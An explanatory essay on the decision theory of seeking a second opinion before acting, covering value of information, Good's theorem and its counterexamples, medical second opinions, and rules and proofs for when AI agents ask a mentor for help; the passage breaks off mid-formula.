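# Asking for a second opinion before acting on an incomplete model of the world

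## What a second opinion can and cannot correct

A second opinion is a judgement that a decision maker gets from another source before acting. Patients ask another surgeon before an operation, editors look for another witness before they print a story, and engineering standards for nuclear plants require outside experts to review a plant's risk analysis. The practice is old and usually inexpensive. It fails when the other source has the same gaps or makes the same mistakes as the person asking, and to that person the failure looks just like confirmation. Decision theorists have worked out what a second opinion is worth, philosophers have argued over what to do when two opinions differ, and psychologists and reliability engineers have measured how often two sources are both wrong.

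Anyone who acts relies on a *world model*, the set of beliefs, explicit or not, used to predict what each available act will lead to. An *act* is an option the decision maker could take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that decision theorists describe an act by its consequence in each possible state of the world. The *asker* makes the decision and bears responsibility for it. The *adviser* is the second source, which may be a person, a document or a computer program.

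In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson compare a world model to a roadmap and write it as a table with acts in the rows and states of the world in the columns. For example, a hiker with an old map wants to reach a mountain hut before dark. She can take one of two routes, and the shorter one crosses a river by a wooden bridge.

| | Bridge dry | Bridge slippery |
|---|---|---|
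| River path | Hut in 4 hours | Hut in 4 hours, after a nervous crossing |
| Ridge track | Hut in 7 hours | Hut in 7 hours |

If all she wants is to arrive early, the river path is the better choice in both columns, and thinking more about the condition of the planks will not change her mind. But the bridge washed out last spring, after her map was made. A newer-looking map copied from the same survey will show the same bridge, while a ranger who walked the path yesterday can tell her that it is gone.

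Schoenbaum (2023) reported in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge and because of Google Maps* that Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, in September 2022, after his car went off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family's lawsuit alleges that Google Maps directed him over it, through a neighbourhood he did not know. The court filing includes emails from a local resident who had reported the collapse through the map's correction feature two years before his death, and a message from Google confirming that it was reviewing her report. These are one side's claims, but state troopers did say that the road had no barrier or warning sign, either of which could have shown him that the map was wrong.

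### Scatter and wrong values

A world model can be wrong in four ways: its estimates can vary randomly, it can contain a wrong value, it can omit a relevant factor, or it can omit a possibility. A second source needs something different to correct each kind of error.

Scatter, or error with no steady direction, is the easiest error for a second opinion to reduce, because another judgement of roughly the same quality is enough. Suppose the hiker measures the 16-kilometre river path by laying a piece of string along it on her map. She reads 15 kilometres, but because the string slips, she might have read 17 on another try. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call it *bracketing* when two estimates fall on different sides of the truth. If a friend reads 18, the average of the two readings is 16.5, which misses by half a kilometre, whereas picking one of them at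 random would miss by 1.5 on average. If the friend reads 14, both readings are too low and their average misses by 1.5, the same as a random pick would on average.

A friend who is less careful than the hiker can still improve the estimate. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) worked out when the average of two estimates is closer to the truth than the first alone. If the second estimate falls on the other side of the truth, the average is better as long as the second is less than three times as far off as the first. Here, that means any reading between 16 and 19. If the second estimate falls on the same side, it has to be closer to the truth than the first.

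Scatter in people's judgements is different from chance in the world. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk analysis treats the randomness of events such as component failures as a separate kind of uncertainty, which more knowledge of the system cannot reduce. Whether a sound-looking plank breaks under the hiker today may be random in this way. If so, an adviser can only help her estimate the probability that it will break.

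A wrong value is harder to correct. The hiker's map gives a walking pace of four kilometres an hour for the river path. The path has grown rough since the survey, so most people now manage little more than three, and the walk takes about five hours. Measuring the string again doesn't correct the pace, and neither does checking the copied map, which prints the same figure. She needs a source that is not wrong in the same direction. She could ask the ranger, or even a gloomy friend who thinks the walk takes six hours, since his error and the map's partly cancel. A source that is wrong in the same direction but by less, such as an estimate of four and a half hours, moves her only part of the way to the right answer.

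Most real estimates contain both random scatter and a shared bias, and averaging removes only the scatter. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, used pools of students' guesses about the calories in various foods. Single guesses missed by 91 calories on average, averages of two guesses by 74, of three by 67 and of six by 55. If the errors had been unrelated, the miss should have shrunk roughly with the square root of the number of guesses, to about 64 calories for two and 37 for six. The smaller improvement suggests that many students erred in the same direction on the same foods. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, a review of this research, describes the errors that cancel as independent, but that word has several exact meanings, which can differ in practice.

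### Missing factors and missing possibilities

A model can still be wrong when every number in it is correct. Modellers call the remaining error *model inadequacy*. UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* quotes a definition in which a prediction will miss the true value even with no uncertainty about the model's parameters.

One reason is a missing factor. The hiker's table leaves out the height of the river. In early summer, melting snow raises the river every afternoon until it covers a stretch of the path on the near bank, and walkers have to wait for it to fall. When she learns this, her columns for dry planks and slippery planks each split in two, one for a low river and one for a high river. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, call this *refinement*, the recognition of an entirely new variable.

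The washed-out bridge is a possibility missing from the hiker's model. The model includes the condition of the bridge but gives it only two values, and the true one is a third. Steele and Stefánsson use the term *expansion* for learning of a further value for a variable one already has. Their book gives the example of a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat because the rent may go up. She adds a column to her table if she realises that the landlord might sell, but splits the existing columns if she realises that interest rates matter.

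A missing factor and a missing possibility cause different errors. If a factor is missing, the possibilities already listed are still correct but too coarse, and a forecast can still be right on average. For example, someone who had timed fifty walks along the river would have an average that included the waiting, even if she never understood where the time went. If a possibility is missing, the truth is not among those listed, and an estimate based on them takes no account of it.

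A second source can correct either gap only if its model contains the missing thing. Having different errors is not enough. A map made before the flood by different surveyors with different instruments may well correct the walking pace, but it still shows the bridge. The ranger can correct both because he timed his own walk and saw from the bank that there was no bridge.

Steele and Stefánsson take a similar case from Australia, where the prickly pear, an imported cactus, had overrun farmland by the 1920s. In their simplified version, a conservationist must decide whether to release a moth that feeds on the plant. She considers two states of the world, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. It does not occur to her that the moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants. (The real moth worked as people hoped, but some other animals that Australians released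 against pests did not.) A colleague who had watched an introduced species get out of hand might have raised this possibility at once, while one who only had a better estimate of the moth's appetite for cactus would not have helped her see it.

The missing item is often ordinary. Steele and Stefánsson call the whole condition *limited awareness*, and they include absent-mindedness, where a person knows that bridges wash out but does not think of it at the time. Almost any adviser may help in that case. But no available adviser can fill some gaps, such as a possibility that is missing from everyone's model. Even supporters of solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reducing the sunlight it absorbs, admit that today's science cannot predict its effects on a global scale.

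The NRC makes a related distinction between known and unknown omissions in its guidance on probabilistic risk assessments, which model the accidents a nuclear plant could suffer and how often. For example, a plant may have no earthquake analysis, or may have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown. Analysts can extend the model to cover these known omissions, or calculate a pessimistic bound to show that they hardly matter. For unknown omissions they rely on other protections, such as safety margins, just as a hiker packs a blanket and an extra meal. The NRC also lists a type of uncertainty that is not among the four flaws, where experts disagree about how to model something, such as how a coolant pump's seals behave when they lose cooling. It acknowledges that this can be hard to distinguish from an uncertain parameter. In the terms used here, a wrong rule is one that contains a wrong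 number or leaves out a factor.

### The probability needed

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true, such as the probability that the bridge is gone given that the ranger reports it gone. *Updating on evidence* means replacing the old probability with the conditional one when you get the evidence. The *expected loss* of an act is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

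Suppose a warier hiker thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the bridge is missing. Suppose also that the ranger would report it missing 95 per cent of the time if it were gone, and 1 per cent of the time if it were standing, because he confused it with another bridge. In 10,000 such situations, the bridge is gone 200 times, and the ranger reports it missing in 190 of them. It is standing the other 9,800 times, and he gives 98 false alarms. So 190 of his 288 reports are true, and after hearing one, the hiker should put the probability that the bridge is gone at 66 per cent.

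By the map's walking times, the ridge takes seven hours. If the bridge is gone, the river path takes eleven, because she walks two hours out, two hours back and then seven on the ridge. If the probability that the bridge is gone is 2 per cent, the river path has an expected time of 4.1 hours, and she should take it. At 66 per cent, the expected time is 8.6 hours, and she should take the ridge. The copied map shows a bridge whether or not the bridge still stands, so looking at it leaves the probability at 2 per cent.

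The first hiker cannot do this calculation, because her table does not include a missing bridge and she has no probability for one. Entering a zero would not help, because the bridge would then be gone in none of the 10,000 situations, and any report from the ranger that it was gone would count as a false alarm. Steele and Stefánsson point out that ordinary updating works for contingencies the model already contains, even when the news is unexpected. For anything else, the set of possibilities itself has to change. When the ranger says that the bridge is gone, he gives her both a new column for her table and the evidence for it.

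Philosophers disagree about how deep this problem goes. One proposed repair is to give every model a catch-all column for whatever else might happen, so that it already covers any new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general account, since nobody can form a definite idea of *all* the other ways the world might be, and some people do not suspect that their model has gaps at all. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism, the theory that rational belief follows the rules of probability and updates as described above, copes well with new possibilities. On her view, a person who becomes aware of a new possibility has got better at telling possibilities apart. This disagreement matters little to someone seeking advice. A column headed "something else" may give the hiker a reason to stop and ask, but the hiker still needs the ranger to mention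 the bridge.

Savage, who laid the foundations of this kind of decision theory, thought it suited only *small worlds*, in which one can always look before one leaps. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts his view that in *large worlds* there are some bridges one cannot cross before coming to them. He called the idea of treating every world as small "ridiculous" and "preposterous". A good adviser makes the hiker's world a little smaller by having already faced some of what the hiker cannot foresee.

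### What a second opinion is not

Gathering more data is the closest alternative to asking for a second opinion. According to a theorem in decision theory, free information never raises the expected loss of someone who uses it properly. But the asker has to interpret the data with the model she already has. If the hiker reads in a weather log that 90 millimetres of rain fell in one night last April, and her model has no link between rain and bridges, she learns only that April was wet. An adviser gives her a conclusion drawn from a different model. The difference is one of degree, because some data need hardly any interpretation. If she walks to the river, for example, she will see that there is no bridge.

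A vote combines several judgements by a rule and the result settles the matter, whereas someone who asks for advice keeps the decision and can give one adviser more weight than another. This matters most for missing possibilities, because ten hikers with copies of the old map will outvote one ranger. Adding more people also improves plain estimates less than one might expect. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article by the Fuqua School of Business, Jack Soll says that going from one person to two adds as much accuracy as going from 10 to 50.

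An audit happens too late to change the action it reviews. A walker who tells the publisher about the bridge may improve the next edition of the map, but she has already lost her afternoon.

Rechecking your own work uses the same model twice, so it can catch a careless mistake but will usually repeat any other error. Herzog and Hertwig measured how much less this helps than asking someone else. They had 101 students in Basel guess the dates of 40 historical events, and the first guesses were off by about 131 years. Some students then simply guessed again, and averaging their two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The others had to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again on that basis, and averaging their guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 points. Averaging one student's first guess with another student's improved it by 7.1 points, though the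 advantage over the second method is uncertain because the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date 7.9, 13.6 and 17.6 per cent of the time, respectively. Even with two different students, both guesses were too early or both too late in most of the remaining cases.

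## What asking is worth before an act

A second opinion takes time and usually money, so people have to decide whether one is worth getting. Decision theorists answer this with the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing instead of choosing at once. The example of a patient with a tumour shows how to calculate it.

Suppose half of all tumours like a patient's are malignant. A doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time says hers is malignant, which raises the probability to 0.7. She can have an operation or leave the tumour alone. On her scale of losses, a needless operation counts as 40, a malignant tumour left in place as 100, and the right choice as zero. Operating has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40, or 12, and leaving the tumour has an expected loss of 0.7 × 100, or 70. If she asks nobody else, she should have the operation.

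She could first ask a second doctor, who is right 90 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of the first doctor's. Of 1,000 patients in her position, 700 would have a malignant tumour, and the second doctor would say "malignant" to 630 of them and "benign" to 70. The other 300 would have a benign tumour, and he would say "benign" to 270 of them and "malignant" to 30. The table shows how much of each plan's expected loss falls under each of his two answers.

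| | He says malignant | He says benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate whatever he says | 1.2 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Leave it whatever he says | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Do as he says | 1.2 | 7 | 8.2 |

If he says "malignant", the probability rises to 0.95 and she has the operation. If he says "benign", it falls to 0.21, and leaving the tumour alone becomes the better choice. Asking lowers her expected loss from 12 to 8.2, so it is worth 3.8. It would be worth less if the two doctors tended to make the same mistakes.

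A second doctor who is right only 70 per cent of the time is worth nothing to her, because his opinion could not change her plan. If he disagreed with the first doctor, the two verdicts would cancel and the probability of malignancy would return to 0.5, where operating still has the lower expected loss, 20 against 50. She should leave the tumour alone only if that probability is below 40/140, or about 0.29. A second doctor's dissent would bring it that low only if he were right more than about 85 per cent of the time.

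So a second opinion has value only if some possible answer would change the decision. This depends on the stakes as well as the adviser. If leaving a malignant tumour counted as 20 instead of 100, the two acts would have similar expected losses, 12 and 14. The doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time could then change the decision, and asking him would be worth 4.2.

The value of an opinion is also the most she should give up to get it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, explains that we can subtract what she gives up by asking from the value of the opinion, even when that loss depends on which state of the world is true. For example, waiting for the second appointment may do harm only if the tumour is malignant. If that harm counts as 5, the expected harm is 3.5, and asking the better doctor is still just worth it. If it counts as 6, the expected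 harm is 4.2, and she should have the operation at once.

### Good's theorem

Before subtracting the cost, asking never made the patient's expected loss larger. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true of decisions in general. According to his theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, as the person deciding judges it. (*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, so a loss is a negative utility.) The proof has four steps:

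1. Someone who chooses now picks a single act, the one with the highest expected utility.
2. The expected utility of any act is a sum of parts, one for each answer the adviser might give, just as the 12 in the table is the sum of 1.2 and 10.8.
3. Someone who asks first can pick a different act for each answer, and so gets the best part in every column.
4. In every column, the best part is at least as good as the part that belongs to the single act from step 1. The sum of the best parts is therefore at least as good too, and it is strictly better unless one act is best after every answer.

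In symbols, let P(s, e) be the probability that the state is s and the adviser answers e, and let U(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s. Then

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s)

where the left side is the value of asking first and the right side is the value of choosing now. As Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out, the two differ only in the order in which one adds up and picks the maximum.

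Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why a probability based on a lot of evidence is a better guide to action than one based on a little, if each is correct relative to its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, found that Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, had published much the same answer in 1931. Torsell illustrates Hosiasson's argument with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80 per cent of the time and blue coins 30 per cent. If 40 per cent of the coins are red, a coin of unknown colour lands heads half the time, and a person betting on the toss wins half her bets. If she can see the colour, she bets on heads for red and tails for blue, and wins 74 per cent. Hosiasson's result covered only repeated bets and relied on assumptions about frequencies, whereas Good's covers any decision and uses only the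 chooser's own degrees of belief.

Frank Ramsey had reached a version of the theorem earlier, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s that he never published. According to Skyrms, Ramsey concluded that news that doesn't settle a question, such as a doctor's opinion, always has positive value unless it is irrelevant. This is stronger than Good's result because Ramsey's chooser adjusts a continuous quantity, such as the dose of a drug, and any change in her beliefs moves the best dose a little. The second doctor's opinion was worthless in the earlier case because the patient had only two acts to choose from, and a small change in her beliefs didn't change which was better.

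Asking does not guarantee a better outcome. Of the 1,000 patients who ask the better doctor, 70 have a malignant tumour and leave it alone because of what he said. Even true information can lead to a worse outcome. In one of Pettigrew's examples, you think that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. You stay in, because going out is worth only 7 on average. If you learn that it is not raining, the average rises to 10 and you go out, but if it turns out to be windy you get 6 instead of 8. Checking for rain was still a good idea beforehand, because it raised your expected utility from 8 to 9.3.

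### Cases where the premises fail

Philosophers have described many cases in which a sensible person would refuse free information. Good's proof is valid, so each of these cases must violate one of the proof's premises.

Getting information sometimes has a hidden drawback. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more, but not if she first read a plot summary that named the villain. Skyrms recalls a comedy film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and assures Abbott that it is dry because he has already lit it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the usual defence of the theorem, that such information was never free. The defence works well enough here. A patient whose second doctor wants to repeat a risky test can count the risk as a drawback of getting the second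 opinion.

Asking works less well when other people react to it. Wheeler retells a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players do not know which of two states holds. Player 2 chooses a safe option that is good in both states, and each player gets 2. If Player 2 learns the state, she will prefer a more profitable option that leaves Player 1 with nothing. Player 1 knows this and protects himself, so Player 2 ends up with at most 1.5. She would like to promise to ignore what she learned, but he has no reason to believe her.

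Good's proof also assumes that the state does not depend on what the chooser does. In *Newcomb's problem*, the chooser can take either a closed box alone or both it and a clear box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Skyrms shows that a follower of this theory should refuse a free look into the closed box, because she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and that would be evidence that the closed one was empty.

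Schwarz describes a case involving the rival *causal decision theory*, which counts only what an act brings about. A predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, or $2 in a white box if she did not. You think both possibilities are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If you do look, you become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your earlier estimate. Patients rarely face such a predictor, so these two cases matter more for the theory of rational choice than for advice.

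Inexact observation is a more practical worry. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions. If the hand is at 53, a person who glances at it can tell only that it is from 52 to 54. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she buys neither. If she looks and the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way wherever the hand is, and she can work this out before she looks. Some philosophers object that people can always tell what their evidence is, in which case she could infer the exact position. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that if the theorem depends on it, the theorem is not a platitude.

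Pettigrew gives a version with a spoken answer. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, with equal probability. If you ask its owner, he says "rose or teal" when it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You can take a gamble that wins 3 if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise. If you don't ask, you should decline, because you would lose a third of a unit on average. But if you ask and take the answer at face value, you will put the probability of teal at one half whichever answer you hear. You will then accept the gamble, so asking makes you worse off on average.

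She can avoid this if she knows how the owner answers. He says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so she should decline after that answer and accept after the other one. Asking then gains her a third of a unit on average. An asker should therefore update on the fact that the adviser gave a particular answer, not just on the answer's content. This is usually possible with advice. For example, a patient knows which word the doctor used, even if she doesn't know whether he was right.

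The proof also assumes that the asker is certain to interpret the answer correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to receive a mindworm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion but then picks the worst option. A more ordinary example is a patient who always does what the last doctor told her. If she consults the second doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time, her expected loss rises from 12 to 24.6. Savage, whose decision theory Good used, argued that information cannot hurt because a person is free to ignore it, but this freedom protects only a person who would use it.

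Good's theorem also assumes that every probability is a single number. Wheeler says he would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, but would not sell one for less than 90, and he sees no fair price in between. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem does not extend to such imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision theories for them.

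Pettigrew discusses an example that shows how someone might prefer not to ask. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One bet pays £1 million if the ball drawn is not red, and a second pays the same if it is not black. A cautious person, who judges each bet by its worst case, prefers the first, because its chance of winning is two-thirds whatever the mixture, while the second's could be as low as one-third. If she first learns that the ball is not yellow, she switches to the second bet, because the chance of red is now at least one-third, while the chance of black may be zero. If she learns that the ball is yellow, both bets win. Asking whether it is yellow would therefore lead her to the second bet, which she considers worse before she asks, so she would pay not to be told. Bradley and Steele favour theories on which such a person may refuse free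 evidence but does not have to.

A patient who knows only that the second doctor is right somewhere between 70 and 95 per cent of the time has a similar difficulty. Following his advice would raise her expected loss by 12.6 if his accuracy is 70 per cent and lower it by 7.9 if it is 95 per cent.

Finally, many people care about risk in ways that expected utility theory does not allow. In the *Allais paradox*, they prefer a certain £1 million to a lottery in which 89 tickets in 100 pay £1 million, 10 pay £5 million and one pays nothing. Yet they also prefer a lottery in which 10 tickets in 100 pay £5 million to one in which 11 pay £1 million. The two choices differ only in 89 of the tickets, which pay £1 million under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second. If such a person learns that her ticket is among those 89, her choice makes no difference. If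 she learns that it is not, the two choices become identical, and she will lose her original preference in at least one of them. She therefore has reason not to find out before making that choice.

Ahmed and Salow say only that these preferences are not obviously irrational. They propose a weaker principle, *Conditionality*, under which a rational person makes her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. The patient could sign a form reading "operate unless the second doctor says benign" and never hear his answer. She could instead sign one reading "operate whatever he says", so having a choice of forms cannot leave her worse off than deciding without him. This holds even if she cares about risk, since she can judge each form as a whole before signing.

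### A second expert after the first

The value of a second opinion also depends on what the first adviser said. If the patient's first doctor had said "benign", she would have put the probability of malignancy at 0.3 and still narrowly chosen the operation. A second doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time could then have changed her mind by agreeing with the first, so asking him would have been worth 10.6. After a first verdict of "malignant", asking the same doctor is worth nothing because neither answer would change her decision.

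Lad and Di Bacco (2000), in *Assessing the Value of a Second Opinion*, calculated what a second opinion was worth for two real experts. Two anthropologists, S and G, had each examined the same 200 skulls from a museum in Florence and given a probability that each skull was male. The museum's records showed that 104 were male and 96 female. An earlier analysis had treated the experts' answers as independent. Lad and Di Bacco rejected this, because anyone who hears that one qualified expert is sure a skull is male should expect the other to lean the same way. They used the record of both experts' answers to calculate the probability that a new skull is male, given any pair of answers.

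S was the better judge. For the male skulls, S never gave a probability below 0.6, while G gave a probability of 0 for five of them. Someone who guesses the sex of a skull by tossing a coin is wrong half the time. By Lad and Di Bacco's measure, S's opinion removes 85 per cent of that risk, which leaves an error rate of about 7.7 per cent. G's opinion removes 74 per cent and leaves about 13.0 per cent, and both together remove 89 per cent and leave about 5.5 per cent. On average, consulting G after S avoids about two errors in 100 skulls, and consulting S after G avoids between seven and eight.

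Individual cases differ widely from these averages. Once S had put the probability of male at 0.75 or higher, G's opinion had no value, because nothing G could say would have changed the verdict. When S said 0.70, asking G was expected to remove 52 per cent of the remaining risk. The figure for 0.65 is only 4 per cent, which is odd, since S was less sure there. Lad and Di Bacco warn that their results are uneven, partly because many pairs of answers never occurred in the data. They also counted both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which suits classifying skulls but, as they note, may not suit medical diagnosis.

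Halasy and Shafrin (2021), in *When Should You Trust Your Doctor?*, built an expected-utility model of medical second opinions and simulated 1,000 patients. Each diagnosis was a random number between 0 and 1, and patients who saw several doctors averaged their diagnoses. A result from 0.25 to 0.75 counted as correct. With one doctor, 50.1 per cent of patients got a wrong diagnosis. A second opinion reduced this to 25.8 per cent, and a third to 16.0 per cent.

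These numbers follow from the assumptions and would be much the same whatever real doctors did. The average of two such random numbers falls outside the correct range exactly a quarter of the time. The simulated doctors also make unrelated errors that cancel out on average, but diagnoses such as "slipped disc" and "tumour" cannot be averaged. Even so, HCPLive's *Doctors and data agree second opinions improve patient outcomes* reported that the study had "confirmed that getting a second opinion cuts the chance of misdiagnosis in half".

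The rest of the model is more informative because it includes reasons a doctor might not give his best judgement. A doctor who examines his own patient again may be reluctant to revise his first diagnosis, even when new symptoms appear. A second doctor has no earlier diagnosis to defend, but may not want to contradict a colleague. In the model, the patient gains from asking a second doctor as long as that doctor's bias is smaller than the first doctor's.

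Halasy and Shafrin also argue that a second opinion can be valuable even when every diagnosis is correct, because doctors have financial reasons to prefer some treatments. A doctor who charges for each service earns more by treating more, while one who receives a fixed sum per patient does not and may treat too little. If a patient asks one of each, the right amount of treatment will usually lie between their recommendations.

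This affects which second doctor is worth paying for. In their example, a visit to a doctor in the insurer's network costs the patient $10 and a visit outside it costs $30. If she is unsure of the diagnosis, three visits within the network are a better use of $30 than one outside it. If she knows the diagnosis but doubts the treatment, more doctors with the same incentives will tend to recommend the same thing, so one who is paid differently may be worth the extra money. If that doctor recommends the same treatment, the patient can be fairly confident it is right.

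## When the flawed model decides whether to ask

The hiker reasoned correctly from her old map, but the map was wrong. The river path was the better choice in every column of her table, so she had no reason to look for a ranger.

Anyone who calculates the value of a second opinion can end up in her position. The argument has four premises:

1. The asker consults an adviser only if she calculates that the advice is worth more than it costs.
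2. The calculation is an average over the answers she might hear, weighted by her own probabilities. Pettigrew defines the value of evidence in this way.
3. Those probabilities come from the same world model that the adviser would be checking.
4. If the model makes an error look very unlikely, it also makes an answer that would reveal the error look very unlikely.

The asker is least likely to seek advice when she is both wrong and sure of herself. Good's theorem does not help her, because the gain it guarantees is calculated from her own beliefs, and she expects that gain to be smaller than the fee.

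Suppose an act gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is harmful, while not acting yields 0. A perfectly informed adviser charges 3. Under the asker's model, the probability of harm is 2 per cent, so she expects 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100, or 7.8, from acting at once. If she asked, she would act only when it was safe, and would expect 9.8 before the fee. Asking therefore seems to be worth 2, which is less than the fee, so she acts without asking. The table shows the average outcome if the model is right and the average outcome if the true risk is 20 per cent.

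| True risk | Act without asking | Ask, and act only if safe | Value of asking | Gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 9.8 | 2 | −1 |
| 20% | −12 | 8 | 20 | 17 |

The figure of 20 depends on what the asker would have done without advice. Someone who knew that the risk was 20 per cent would not act without advice, so the adviser would be worth only 8 to that person. The other 12 comes from preventing a mistake that the asker does not know she is making.

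Too much caution can have the same effect. If her model put the risk at 90 per cent, she would decide not to act and would value asking the adviser at only 1. If the true risk were 2 per cent, asking would actually be worth 9.8.

A Bayesian might object that her probability of harm should already include her doubts about the model. If she thinks there is one chance in ten that the risk is really 20 per cent, her overall probability of harm is 3.8 per cent, and asking is worth the fee. This is correct, and it helps anyone who has such doubts. But she may have nothing to base the "one chance in ten" on except the experience that misled her about the risk. And if her model omits a possibility altogether, she has no probability for it that she could adjust.

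Eilat and Eliaz (2024) study whether a person with a wrong model would pay for a better one. They use the largest regret compatible with what she already knows instead of probabilities. This gives an upper bound on what she could think she might gain. In this example the bound could be as high as 100, the loss from a harmful act, so a fee of 3 would look reasonable, but so would a fee of 90.

Choosing among acts makes the problem worse. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) describes how a planner that relies on a learned model tends to choose options whose value the model overestimates. If ten acts are equally good and the estimates of their value vary at random, the act with the highest estimate is probably overrated. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong about the act the planner chooses.

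### Rules for asking

One way out is to reject the first premise and follow a rule that does not depend on how confident the asker is in the case at hand. She could ask before any act she cannot undo. The conservationist could follow this rule without foreseeing that the moth might eat native plants. She only has to know that nobody can recall an insect after releasing it.

She could also ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a computer program a version of this rule. Before it acts, the program looks for the most similar past situation in which a mentor chose the same act, and asks for help if even that one is too different. The program never has to estimate the danger, but it can only compare the features it records. The river path has the same length and slope after a flood as before, so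 a program that recorded only those features would find nothing unfamiliar.

Asking in a random share of cases requires no judgement about the case. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for limiting how often a program acts alone when help would have improved its output. Some random asking is necessary because the program can find out whether help would have mattered only by getting it. The method scores each case for how useful help is likely to be, always asks above a threshold, and sometimes asks at random below it. When a random request turns out to have been useful, the threshold falls and the program asks more often. If it asks in 5 per cent of the low-scoring cases, each useful random request counts about 20 times, to represent the similar cases it did not check.

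They tested this on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method asked for help far less often than the model did when deciding for itself, and missed useful help at a similar or lower rate. The model asked often but frequently in the wrong cases, so its own decisions were not simply overconfident.

In the example above, asking about a random 5 per cent of 1,000 acts would mean 50 consultations and cost 150. The adviser would find about one harmful act if the risk were 2 per cent, and about ten if it were 20 per cent. At a risk of 2 per cent, the chance of finding ten or more would be less than one in a million. The asker would soon know her model was wrong, though she would have carried out about 95 per cent of the harmful acts in the meantime.

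She can also keep a record of how often she was wrong when she felt this sure. If 20 of the last 100 acts that she rated at 2 per cent did harm, her record suggests a risk of about 20 per cent. Asking is worth the fee once the risk is above 3 per cent, so she should ask before the next act she rates at 2 per cent. But those 20 harms cost her 2,000, and she cannot build up a record for mistakes that she could make only once. A record can also combine kinds of cases that should be kept separate, since a person may judge bridges well and mushrooms badly.

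All these rules have drawbacks. If the model is right, asking every time loses 1 per act. Frequent asking can also cause *alarm fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because most are false alarms. If each act has a 2 per cent risk of harm, an adviser who reviews every act will approve 49 out of 50, and may stop looking closely. Even if he misses half of the harmful acts, asking him is still worth 10 when the true risk is 20 per cent. Requiring questions only for irreversible acts and a small random share of the others reduces both the losses from asking and the number of false alarms.

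A deeper objection is that a rule also rests on a model. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which acts are irreversible and which situations count as similar, and may decide wrongly. But a rule needs to be right only about a kind of act, which usually takes less knowledge than predicting what one act will do. People can also write the rule before they have a plan to defend, and ask others to check it. This makes the rule less likely to contain the same error as the model, though it still could.

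### Proofs about agents that ask for help

Computer scientists have studied this as a problem for an *agent*, a program that acts repeatedly in an unfamiliar environment. Many learning methods find out what works by trying every action, which is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. In a "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent can only guess which is which unless it has another source of information, such as a mentor who shows what he would do.

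In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues first proved that having a mentor is not enough in general. If an agent asks for help in a smaller and smaller share of its decisions, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in another. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up over a long run.

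They then proved that an agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The mentor's way of choosing must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and his choices must carry over between similar situations. In symbols,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

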